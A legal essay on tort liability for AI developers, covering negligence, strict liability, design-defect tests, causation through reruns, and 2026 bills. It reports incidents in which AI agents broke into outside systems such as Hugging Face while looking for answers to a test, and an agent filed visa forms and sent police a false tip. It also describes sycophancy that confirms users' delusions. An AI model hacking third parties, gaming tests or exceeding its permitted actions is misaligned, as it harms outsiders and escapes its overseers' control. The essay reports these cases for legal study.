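| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whoever carries on the activity | That the activity meets the legal test and the harm is of the kind that makes it dangerous |
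| Employer-style liability | Whoever the system was working for | That the conduct would have been a tort if human, and was part of the assigned work |

### The abnormally dangerous activity test

Section 519 of the *Restatement (Second)* makes a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable for the resulting harm to people, land or movable property. This liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Under this rule, a blasting contractor must pay for a window that the explosion shatters, but not for the injuries of a pedestrian who trips over a crate of dynamite.

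Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify for strict liability. A judge weighs them together, and no single factor is decisive. Training a frontier model and releasing it are separate activities, and the factors apply to them differently.

| Section 520 factor | Training and internal testing | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Growing, as agents under test have reached outside systems | High across millions of users, though low in any one conversation |
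| Harm likely to be great | Depends on what the model can do | Depends on what the model can do and who uses it |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Isolation can remove much of it | Developers cannot predict every failure or misuse |
| Not in common usage | Few companies train frontier models | Use is already widespread |
| Unsuitable location | Little relevance | Little relevance |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Hard to show, since every useful model needs training | Hard to show for a general model, easier for one dangerous capability |

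Supporters of strict liability rely most on the third factor. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. "Ultrahazardous" is the older name for the same category.

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows how much the third factor can matter. After a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, a federal appeals court refused to hold the company that shipped it strictly liable. Judge Posner reasoned that negligence liability is enough for such leaks because care can prevent them, and that strict liability is for dangers that remain when everyone is careful. By this reasoning, an AI developer that says better precautions would have prevented an incident helps a plaintiff prove negligence, while one that says no precaution could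 have prevented it strengthens the case for strict liability.

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when "all actors" take reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Misuse fits the first requirement poorly, because a person who uses a model to build a weapon is not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. According to the commentary to section 20, the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale. An agent that escapes during testing fits the first requirement better, since no user has misused it.

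Common usage is a harder obstacle to strict liability. The commentary treats electricity supply as common even where one company runs all the wires, because most buildings are connected to them. A developer could argue the same about AI, even though only a few companies train frontier models. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make it harder to call even those capabilities uncommon. Under section 520, common usage only weighs against strict liability, but under section 20 it rules strict liability out.

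A court could avoid part of this problem by applying strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be unclear. If conducting a complex cyberattack on critical infrastructure counts, a court must still decide whether finding flaws in sophisticated code does. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to consider how much risk each capability creates and what justifies releasing it, which courts already do under negligence law. This objection is strong against a test that courts would develop case by case, but a legislature can avoid it by defining the harm instead of the capability.

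### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that the prospect of liability could make developers more cautious, but that current US law is not set up for catastrophic risk. Weil claims that training and deploying advanced systems creates risks for other people, and that developers will not give those risks enough weight unless they have to pay for them. Weil's plan includes strict liability, insurance requirements, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

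Weil objects that courts applying negligence examine only a narrow set of precautions. A plaintiff has to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. A plaintiff can fairly easily show that a company skipped a standard test or left out a filter that its competitors use, but it is much harder to show that the company should have spent twice as much on alignment research or waited six months for better methods, because nobody can tell a jury how much either would have reduced the risk. A developer that expects courts to look only at tests and filters has a financial reason to spend on those and neglect alignment.

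In the earlier invented example, $1.2m a year of alignment work reduced expected harm by $2m a year. Under negligence, if a court cannot tell whether the developer did enough of this work, a developer that passes the visible checks saves $1.2m a year by skipping it. Under strict liability, skipping it would add $2m a year to the developer's expected damages, so the developer would do the work without a court having to assess it.

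In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that negligence "has no purchase" on failures that come "from emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". The only way to avoid these failures may be to train or release less, and Weil thinks negligence does not cover choices about how much of an activity to do.

Ramakrishnan calls this inaccurate. A court can find it negligent to release a model at all if the remaining risk is too great. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The defendants instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. A jury might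 well punish a company that admitted releasing something it could not control.

These examples show that negligence can cover a reckless release, but they do less to answer Weil's point about smaller choices. *Lance* concerned a drug that nobody should take, whereas a court assessing an AI developer may have to decide whether a useful model needed another three months of safety research. Negligence is much better suited to the first kind of case than the second.

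Ramakrishnan also proposes that when a model malfunctions in a clear and serious way, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury should be able to infer negligence from that alone. This resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the rule that lets a jury infer carelessness when a barrel falls from a warehouse window. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Either version would spare plaintiffs much of the cost of finding out what happened inside the company. But a developer could still defend itself with records of its tests and filters, so it would still have an incentive to favour visible precautions over alignment.

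Negligence also helps bring facts to light, because plaintiffs have a reason to investigate what a company did. The complaint in *Raine*, for instance, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. But negligence also gives companies the incentive described earlier to avoid creating evidence against themselves. Strict liability weakens that incentive, since a company would be liable whatever it knew, although knowledge could still lead to punitive damages.

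### Benefits to others, open models and very large losses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper, Weil says that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the proposals could pass. Ramakrishnan instead objects mainly that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they receive only part of the benefit.

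Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm that remains after reasonable care, but it earns nothing from benefits to people who do not pay it. It will therefore withhold any capability whose expected harm exceeds its own earnings, even if the total benefit to society exceeds the harm. Suppose that a model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine earn the developer $2m, benefit others by $5m and cause $4m of expected harm (invented figures). Society gains $3m from these answers, but a strictly liable developer loses $2m and will make the model refuse to give them. Under negligence, a court can weigh all the benefits and find that offering the answers was reasonable.

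Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes and leave liability to deal with the harm. This is sound in theory, but Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change what the model does. The developer would keep the money and still save $2m by having the model refuse. Only a subsidy for the answers the model would otherwise refuse to give would help, and a government would struggle to design one for each of a model's uses.

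The objection is strongest when the harm comes from information a model provided or from misuse of the model. It would be strange to hold a developer liable for a cryptocurrency theft because its model had taught the thief to program. The objection is much weaker when an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, because the break-in benefits nobody except perhaps the company running the agent. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability for clear malfunctions, if carefully defined, would largely avoid his objections, although he thinks negligence law can produce nearly the same result. The two scholars therefore disagree less about rogue agents than about misuse.

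Open models are a difficult case for strict liability. A developer that gives away a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, earns little from each copy, so v is small even when e is large. It also cannot monitor users or withdraw the model after release. Under strict liability, some developers would probably stop releasing weights. That would reduce misuse, but it would also deprive outside researchers of models they can inspect, and defenders of tools for finding security flaws. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists the loss of open-source development among the possible drawbacks. Another is that developers might move into their customers' businesses, because a developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes would want to control how the model was used.

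Strict liability also becomes less effective when the damages would exceed the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5bn in assets and a possible disaster costing $200bn. Three safety programmes are available, and the cheapest cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
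|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The developer can lose no more than $5bn, so under strict liability it chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a reason to adopt the better programmes, because a careful developer can avoid liability. In this example, that is true of the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one. If courts require the advanced programme, complying costs $50m, which is less than the $60m expected cost of negligently choosing the basic one. If courts require the comprehensive programme, complying costs $200m, so the developer expects to save money by ignoring the standard. Negligence improves on strict liability here, but neither rule gets the developer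 to take the best precautions.

Ramakrishnan offers the most detailed defence of the argument that existing law is sufficient, but his own claims are more limited. He wants courts to change negligence law in two respects and concludes that liability alone cannot govern frontier AI. He calls for regulation that would let government bodies or independent experts check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

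### The 2026 agent intrusions as a test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The company did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, according to Reuters reporting cited by Porcaro, and it later disclosed that several other public services had been breached. By October, AI companies had disclosed multiple cases of their models hacking outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

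Anthropic's case was less serious. An internal research agent tried to fill out visa applications on State Department forms and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn reports that the applications were incomplete and the police system marked the tip as spam, but that Anthropic did not tell the governments until months later.

Negligence can apply to these cases even though they involved no outside user and no sale, because its duty of care depends on neither. Hugging Face would have a fairly good case that OpenAI breached that duty. A jury could ask whether OpenAI had isolated its agents properly and why it took so long to notice what they had done. It could answer both questions without deciding whether OpenAI had done enough alignment research. Negligence would therefore give developers a strong reason to contain and monitor their agents, but a weaker one to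 train agents that would not try to break out.

Damage is a bigger obstacle than breach. Porcaro describes the data reported stolen, answers to a test of hacking ability, as fairly benign. Hugging Face's losses may consist mainly of the cost of investigating and securing its systems, which raises the earlier problem of purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap the "remedial black-hole problem". He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care that AI agents do not do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Breaking into another company's systems would clearly count.

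Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would not fill this gap. Section 20 covers only physical harm, and section 519 only harm to people, land and movable property. Hugging Face would no longer have to prove carelessness, which is probably the easier part of its case, but it would still have to show that it suffered a kind of harm these sections cover. This weakens Porcaro's claim that strict liability already provides a framework for such incidents.

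Employer-style liability fits these cases better. An employee who breaks into another company's computers may commit an intentional tort such as trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property). The employer is liable unless the employee was pursuing a separate course of conduct that served none of the employer's purposes. OpenAI's agents appear to have been looking for answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, so a court could treat the break-in as part of their work. The false police tip would be harder to connect with an assigned task. Hugging Face would still have to prove every element of the tort against OpenAI. In California, for example, trespass to a computer system requires damage to the system or interference with its working, under *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003).

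Ramakrishnan has several objections to using this rule more widely. The rule is hard to apply to the developer of an open model, because a model running on a stranger's computer is not working for the company that trained it. It can also make liability depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a user tells one chatbot that she is suicidal, and a week later a second chatbot from the same company gives her dangerous information. The second chatbot had no information about the first conversation, so its answer was arguably not careless, even though the company could have passed on the warning.

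The rule also works badly when nobody can say what counts as carelessness in a model. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but if most doctors already use the model, the comparison is circular. These objections matter less for a developer's own agents, because the developer controls them and sets their tasks, and Ramakrishnan accepts that a court could judge conduct resembling an intentional tort without much conceptual difficulty. Limiting employer-style liability to agents that a company runs for itself would avoid most of these problems.

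### The proposed statutes

Legislators can choose a standard directly, and four proposals from 2026 take different approaches. The most detailed is *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It would classify frontier AI development as ultrahazardous, but only when a model causes catastrophic harm. Such harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1bn in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in a single event or over any 12 months. Illinois bill SB 3444 uses a similar threshold, but to protect developers from liability.

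The model bill covers general-purpose systems that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. All the frontier developers involved would be jointly and severally liable and could seek contribution from one another. The bill exempts deployers and users from this liability and voids contracts that make other companies indemnify a frontier developer.

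Developers that release a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for catastrophic harm from later versions and uses, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Courts would still have to decide what was foreseeable, which is one of the questions that make negligence cases hard. The developer could no longer defend itself by arguing that it had been careful, but it could argue that nobody would have expected a particular modification or use.

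The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly fall below the threshold. The $100m that Hugging Face demanded is only a tenth of the required property damage, and most of it may not be for property damage. The bill would let victims of smaller incidents keep their existing claims. But the 12-month rule could cover more than the word "catastrophic" suggests if courts let plaintiffs combine many separate deaths connected with the same chatbot.

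The other three proposals come from members of Congress. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. The bill could help hacking victims who have suffered no physical damage if courts treated it as an addition to existing law, but it would make many cases harder to win if it replaced negligence.

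The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, focuses on victims who had no dealings with the developer. It would make it easier for these third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* likewise describes it as a way for people harmed by AI to claim damages from developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a description that closely fits the Hugging Face break-in.

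| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, without proof of fault | Template published in July |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developers and those who operate or deploy agents | Hacking by agents, with recklessness as the standard in Hawley's plan | Introduced by 1 October; not law |
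| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to third parties | Draft released on 7 October; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft; not law |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any federal bill that has not passed by then will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control. On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any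 harm. Kahn calls this the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI developers.

Under existing law, liability for AI harms depends mostly on negligence, and courts have hardly begun to decide what negligence law requires of AI developers. Legal experts told Eastland that current law on cybersecurity and defective products may be too weak for federal authorities to hold anyone responsible for harm done by agents. Criminal hacking laws may also be hard to apply. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that they can require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. He thinks state tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

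If Congress does nothing, state courts will choose the standard one case at a time. They may get guidance from the American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* supply the tests for abnormally dangerous activities. In October 2024 the institute's council approved a project to set out principles of civil liability for AI, based on existing tort law. Ramakrishnan is a participant.

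## Proving that a model's design was defective

Product liability may apply if a court treats an AI system as a product, or if a legislature passes a law like a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which classifies frontier models as products. Either way, the victim must prove that the product was defective. The *Restatement (Third)*, excerpted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, lists three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks and leaving them out made the product not reasonably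 safe.

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture, which is a manufacturing defect because the other bottles are sound. An AI model could have a manufacturing defect if, for instance, a server loaded a corrupted copy of the weights. But copies of a model are normally identical, and a chatbot that encourages suicide is usually running exactly the weights its developer released. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks such a failure is probably a design defect. This makes the victim's case harder, because liability for a design usually depends on what else the maker could reasonably have done.

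Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that courts could instead hold AI developers strictly liable for harmful outputs, however good their safeguards were, but should not. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. An airbag's maker intends it to open under certain physical conditions, so an airbag that meets its specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. An AI developer often specifies the safe outcome itself, such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful output counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for adding safety measures. Courts could avoid it by treating the filter and the training, not the goal behind them, as the intended design.

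Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are the reporters, or lead drafters, of the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. It will produce principles instead of a restatement because there are too few AI cases to restate, and it was still being drafted in May 2026, according to Ballard Spahr's *Today’s Podcast Episode* (2026).

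### Why strict liability for design resembles negligence

When section 402A appeared in 1965, most product cases were about manufacturing defects, and the standard was whether an ordinary consumer would consider the product unreasonably dangerous. Plaintiffs later sued over complex products that injured people even when built as designed. Most courts responded by weighing a design's risks against its benefits, a test that Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, calls "negligence-inflected".

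Jurors cannot find a design defective just because a safer one was possible. A chatbot that refused every medical question would be safer than one that answered them, but jurors must also consider the safer design's disadvantages, as they would in a negligence case. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that in design cases "no practical difference exists between negligence and strict liability; the claims merge". The quotation comes from the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model instruction that judges give to juries.

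A jury can still focus on different things under the two claims. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose staff miss someone misusing a model because they fail to monitor how people use it. The model needs no redesign, so only a negligence claim fits. Sharkey says that plaintiffs can support a product claim by citing a developer's choices about training data, testing and hyperparameters (the settings that control training). Ramakrishnan accepts this but worries that jurors will misjudge those choices if their instructions mention only "an alternative design".

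Plaintiffs can also plead negligence, but a jury's finding that the design was not defective may defeat that claim too. The court in *Lambert* reasoned that General Motors could not have negligently designed a vehicle whose design was not defective.

### The consumer-expectations test

California lets plaintiffs choose between two tests for a design defect, or use both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. The Judicial Council of California sets out how this works:

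1. The judge decides whether ordinary consumers can form minimum safety expectations about this product in the circumstances of this failure. If that is debatable, the jury decides.
2. The plaintiff shows how they used the product, what happened, and which of its features bear on safety. The use must have been intended or reasonably foreseeable.
3. The jurors decide whether the product fell short, relying on their own sense of what a reasonable consumer expects. Experts generally may not tell them what consumers expect, and the maker may not argue that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.
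4. The plaintiff proves that the failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

The consumer expectations test can apply to complex products, since people don't need to understand neural networks to expect that a chatbot will not encourage a child to kill himself. It is less clear what ordinary people expect when a chatbot compares two cancer treatments, or when a coding agent has permission to change a live database. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court reserved this test for failures that users can judge from everyday experience, so a judge would probably apply the risk-benefit test to the treatment and database cases. Everyday experience can also work against the plaintiff. Most users know that chatbots get facts wrong, so an ordinary factual error may not fall below their expectations.

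Third parties can also rely on the test, because California courts treat anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable as a user of the product. But a car rental customer can hardly have expectations about an agent they don't know exists.

Geistfeld wants courts to revive this test for AI. They would ask whether a guardrail performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, and adequately warned consumers do not expect it to remove every risk. This would eliminate the perfection tax. But it would also let developers limit their liability easily by warning of more risks, and it is poorly suited to cases where the victim never saw the warning. Courts would have to hold that a general notice about mistakes does not adequately warn anyone that a chatbot might encourage suicide.

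### The risk-utility test

Under California's other test, the plaintiff first has to prove that the defendant made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. According to the jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors should consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what its costs and disadvantages would have been.

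The test for a defective design varies by state. In Texas, the plaintiff has to prove that a safer alternative design existed, as the state's highest court explained in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007). The *Restatement (Third)* also requires an alternative design, but Sharkey reports that courts have not widely adopted this demanding version of the test. Nevada has long judged designs by consumer expectations. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Trejo* (2017), a Nevada case included in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a jury awarded $4.5m over the roof of a Ford Excursion.

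Suppose a developer left out a safeguard that detects users in crisis and changes how its chatbot responds to them. The safeguard would cost $3m a year to run and would make the chatbot refuse some harmless requests, which would cost another $2m a year in lost usefulness. It would prevent two injuries a year, each valued at $4m. Leaving it out makes the design defective, because the safeguard would cost $5m and prevent $8m of harm. If the refusals cost $6m instead, the total cost would be $9m, more than the harm prevented, and leaving the safeguard out would not be a defect. The table adds a case in which the safeguard prevents only one injury.

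| Case | Running cost | Lost usefulness | Total cost | Harm prevented | Is omitting it a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few wrongful refusals | $3m | $2m | $5m | $8m | Yes |
| Many wrongful refusals | $3m | $6m | $9m | $8m | No |
| Few refusals, one injury prevented | $3m | $2m | $5m | $4m | No |

If the safeguard wrongly refuses few requests, it is worth its cost when it prevents more than 1.25 injuries a year. A jury will seldom know the number so precisely, so the burden of proof can decide the case. If jurors cannot tell whether the safeguard would prevent one injury or two, the developer should lose in California, where it has to justify the design, and win in Texas, where the plaintiff has to prove that the alternative was better.

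### What counts as an alternative design

Training is an automated search that sets a language model's weights, so nobody chooses them individually the way engineers choose each part of a car. Ramakrishnan therefore describes the weights as "discovered rather than designed". To prove a design defect, a plaintiff has to point to something the developer did choose, or could have chosen.

| Alternative | What the plaintiff could use as evidence | What the developer might reply |
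|---|---|---|
| Different training | Internal tests of versions trained in other ways | The model would have been worse at other tasks |
| Age checks | Other services that use them | They shut out adults and collect personal data |
| Crisis handling | Other chatbots' replies to the same messages | Too many false alarms |
| Automated monitoring | Warning signs in the user's logs | It would invade users' privacy |
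| Limits on autonomy | Similar agents that ask before deleting data | Constant requests for approval make an agent useless |
| A competitor's safer model | The same prompts given to both models | The other model is less capable or has different users |
| The developer's own earlier version | The company's tests of both versions | The earlier version was unsafe in other ways |

Defects in an app's features are the easiest of these to prove. Berbari and Laws explain that claims about missing age checks and content controls survived in *Garcia*. Plaintiffs suing social media companies have also focused on features such as continuous scrolling, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*.

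An expert can also fairly easily test a change to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a system prompt that tells a model to give great weight to pleasing the user, and the model therefore confirms a psychotic user's delusions. An expert could remove that instruction and see how the replies change.

A competitor's model may show that a safer design was feasible. But two companies' models differ in many ways, so it may be impossible to tell which difference made one safer. An earlier version of the developer's own model is often a better comparison, because the company has already released it and has probably run the same tests on both.

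A later, safer version of a model is harder to use as evidence. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove a defect by showing that the maker later fixed the product, but they may allow the evidence if the maker denies that a fix was feasible. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases.

### Would the alternative have changed this output?

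The plaintiff also has to connect the missing design to their injury. Ramakrishnan discusses Weil's argument that this will often be difficult with AI. Even if a developer carelessly skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have led the company to change the model or hold it back, and that this would have prevented the injury.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce a harmless reply one time and a dangerous reply the next. A single rerun therefore proves little, but many reruns can support an estimate. Suppose an expert gives the original model the same conversation 1,000 times and gets 200 dangerous replies. With the safeguard added, the same test produces 40. The safeguard prevents 160 of the 200 dangerous replies, so there is an 80% chance that it would have prevented the one in this case. A civil plaintiff normally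 needs to show a chance of more than 50%. If the number had fallen only to 120, the chance would be 40% and the plaintiff would not meet that standard, even though the safeguard would prevent many dangerous replies across all users.

This calculation assumes that the safeguard never causes a dangerous reply that the original model would have avoided. Plaintiffs in toxic chemical cases often use similar reasoning when they try to show that exposure more than doubled their risk. Ballard Spahr's summary of an interview with Geistfeld likewise compares AI cases to those about drugs, toxic substances and medical malpractice.

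Reruns are useful only if they recreate the original conditions, including the exact version of the model, the system prompt, the filters, any stored memory of earlier chats and the settings that control randomness. Developers often update models and retire old ones, so a plaintiff may need an early court order requiring the developer to preserve the old version. A months-long relationship with a chatbot is particularly hard to replay. Starting from the last message leaves out how a safer model would have behaved earlier, but starting from the first means someone has to guess how the user would have answered each new reply.

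Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same prompts. They can help to prove a defect by showing that one design is safer on average than another, but they provide little evidence of whether the safer design would have changed a particular conversation.

Blocking a reply does not always prevent the injury, because the user can try again. If a safeguard blocks each request for dangerous information 80% of the time and a determined user tries ten times, there is about an 89% chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent. The user's circumstances also matter. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI alleges that the teenager already had a mental illness.

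Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the rules on causation when there is strong evidence of negligence. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, held that a jury may infer causation if an act was negligent because it increased the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. Under this approach, a plaintiff whose reruns show only a 40% chance might still reach a jury. But the plaintiff would need strong evidence that the developer had done something wrong, which makes a strict liability claim resemble negligence even more.

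In many states, a plaintiff can avoid comparing designs because the jury may infer a defect from a clear malfunction, much as EU courts can presume one. Texas generally does not allow this. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let courts across the country infer that an AI system was defective if the harm was of a kind that "ordinarily" results from a defect. Lanphear, writing on a blog for defence lawyers, objects that a model's output varies so much with its training, guardrails and prompts that it is hard to call any result ordinary. The objection is reasonable when a chatbot has given bad advice, but less so when an agent has broken into a stranger's computers. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar inference for negligence cases, which would deal with much of the problem because it could be limited to behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional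 tort if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety.

### Warnings and unknown risks

A plaintiff who cannot identify a better design may still be able to argue that the company failed to warn of a risk. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must show that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the company distributed the product. The danger must also have been substantial, and ordinary consumers must not have been likely to recognise it.

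The plaintiff then has to show that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in the harm. Some courts make this easier by presuming that people heed warnings, but that presumption is less convincing for a user who is already delusional or a child who clicks past a notice. A proposal from James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the reporters of the *Restatement (Third)*'s volume on product liability, could make the claim harder to prove. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they would require plaintiffs to propose a "reasonable alternative warning".

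Warnings do little to help third parties, who usually don't see them. A better warning on PocketOS's screen might have led the company to restrict its agent, but could not have prompted the rental businesses to keep their own copies of their bookings.

A developer can also argue that nobody could have known about the risk, which lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), California's highest court allowed such evidence in failure-to-warn cases. The company is held to what an expert in the field would know, even if it knew less. Ramakrishnan cites published research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so a developer could hardly call that risk unknowable today. The defence would be stronger for a kind of agent behaviour that no laboratory had seen before.

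The argument that a danger was unknown carries less weight in a design case. Jurors consider what was feasible at the time under the risk-utility test, but a California appeals court has held that scientists' knowledge of a danger is irrelevant to what consumers expected under the consumer-expectations test. A developer who is excused for not warning of an unknown danger could therefore still be liable for a design that fell below ordinary expectations.

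A developer's duty continues after release. The *Restatement (Third)* requires a seller to warn customers after a sale if it knows, or should know, of a substantial risk and a reasonable seller would warn them. Sharkey concludes that even developers that test a model before release and record the results cannot ignore dangers that emerge in use. A developer that hosts its own model would struggle to argue that it could not reach users.

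### Logs, test results and expert witnesses

Many scholars think that AI's opacity will usually make it infeasible to prove a defect, according to an abstract by Geistfeld that Robinette has posted. For this reason, some favour strict liability without proof of a defect. Henderson (2026) disagrees in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, arguing that negligence and product liability have a long record of dealing with new technologies. Reruns of a model and comparisons between its versions support Henderson's view, because neither requires tracing a decision through a neural network. But both require access to records that the developer usually holds.

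In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. A plaintiff can ask for chat logs, test results and staff messages about them. This works best against a developer that hosts its own model, because the developer can log how people use the model. If a criminal downloads an open model and uses it in a cyberattack, the victim may be unable to prove which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release models openly, which is riskier.

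Test records can help either side. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI states that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. The plaintiffs therefore have good reason to examine what the tests measured. A test of single messages, for example, would reveal little about conversations that last for months. A bad test result can help prove a defect.

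Plaintiffs also need experts who can explain the records to a jury, and Ramakrishnan warns that such experts may be hard to find. Former employees of AI companies founded many of the leading organisations that test models and make up most of their staff. Some probably still own shares in their old employers. These organisations also depend on the developers for access to models. Academics, too, have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

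### Filters and deeper alignment work

This makes some precautions much easier to prove than others. An expert can switch on a filter and count how many dangerous and harmless replies it blocks. Testing a different training method may cost millions of dollars, and usually only the developer can do it. Weil's criticism that negligence rewards visible precautions therefore also applies to the risk-utility test.

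One reply is that plaintiffs can use developers' own evaluations to prove what better alignment work would have achieved. Suppose a company tested two versions of a model before release. The first confirmed users' delusions in 8% of test conversations, and the second did so in 3% but scored slightly lower on user satisfaction. If the company released the first version, a plaintiff could use the company's records to show that a safer design was feasible, how much it would have lowered user satisfaction and how much harm it would have prevented. The records would also help prove causation, because the safer version confirmed delusions less than half as often.

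This reply works for training methods that the developer compared, but not for research that nobody carried out. It gives developers another reason not to test safer versions that they do not expect to release.

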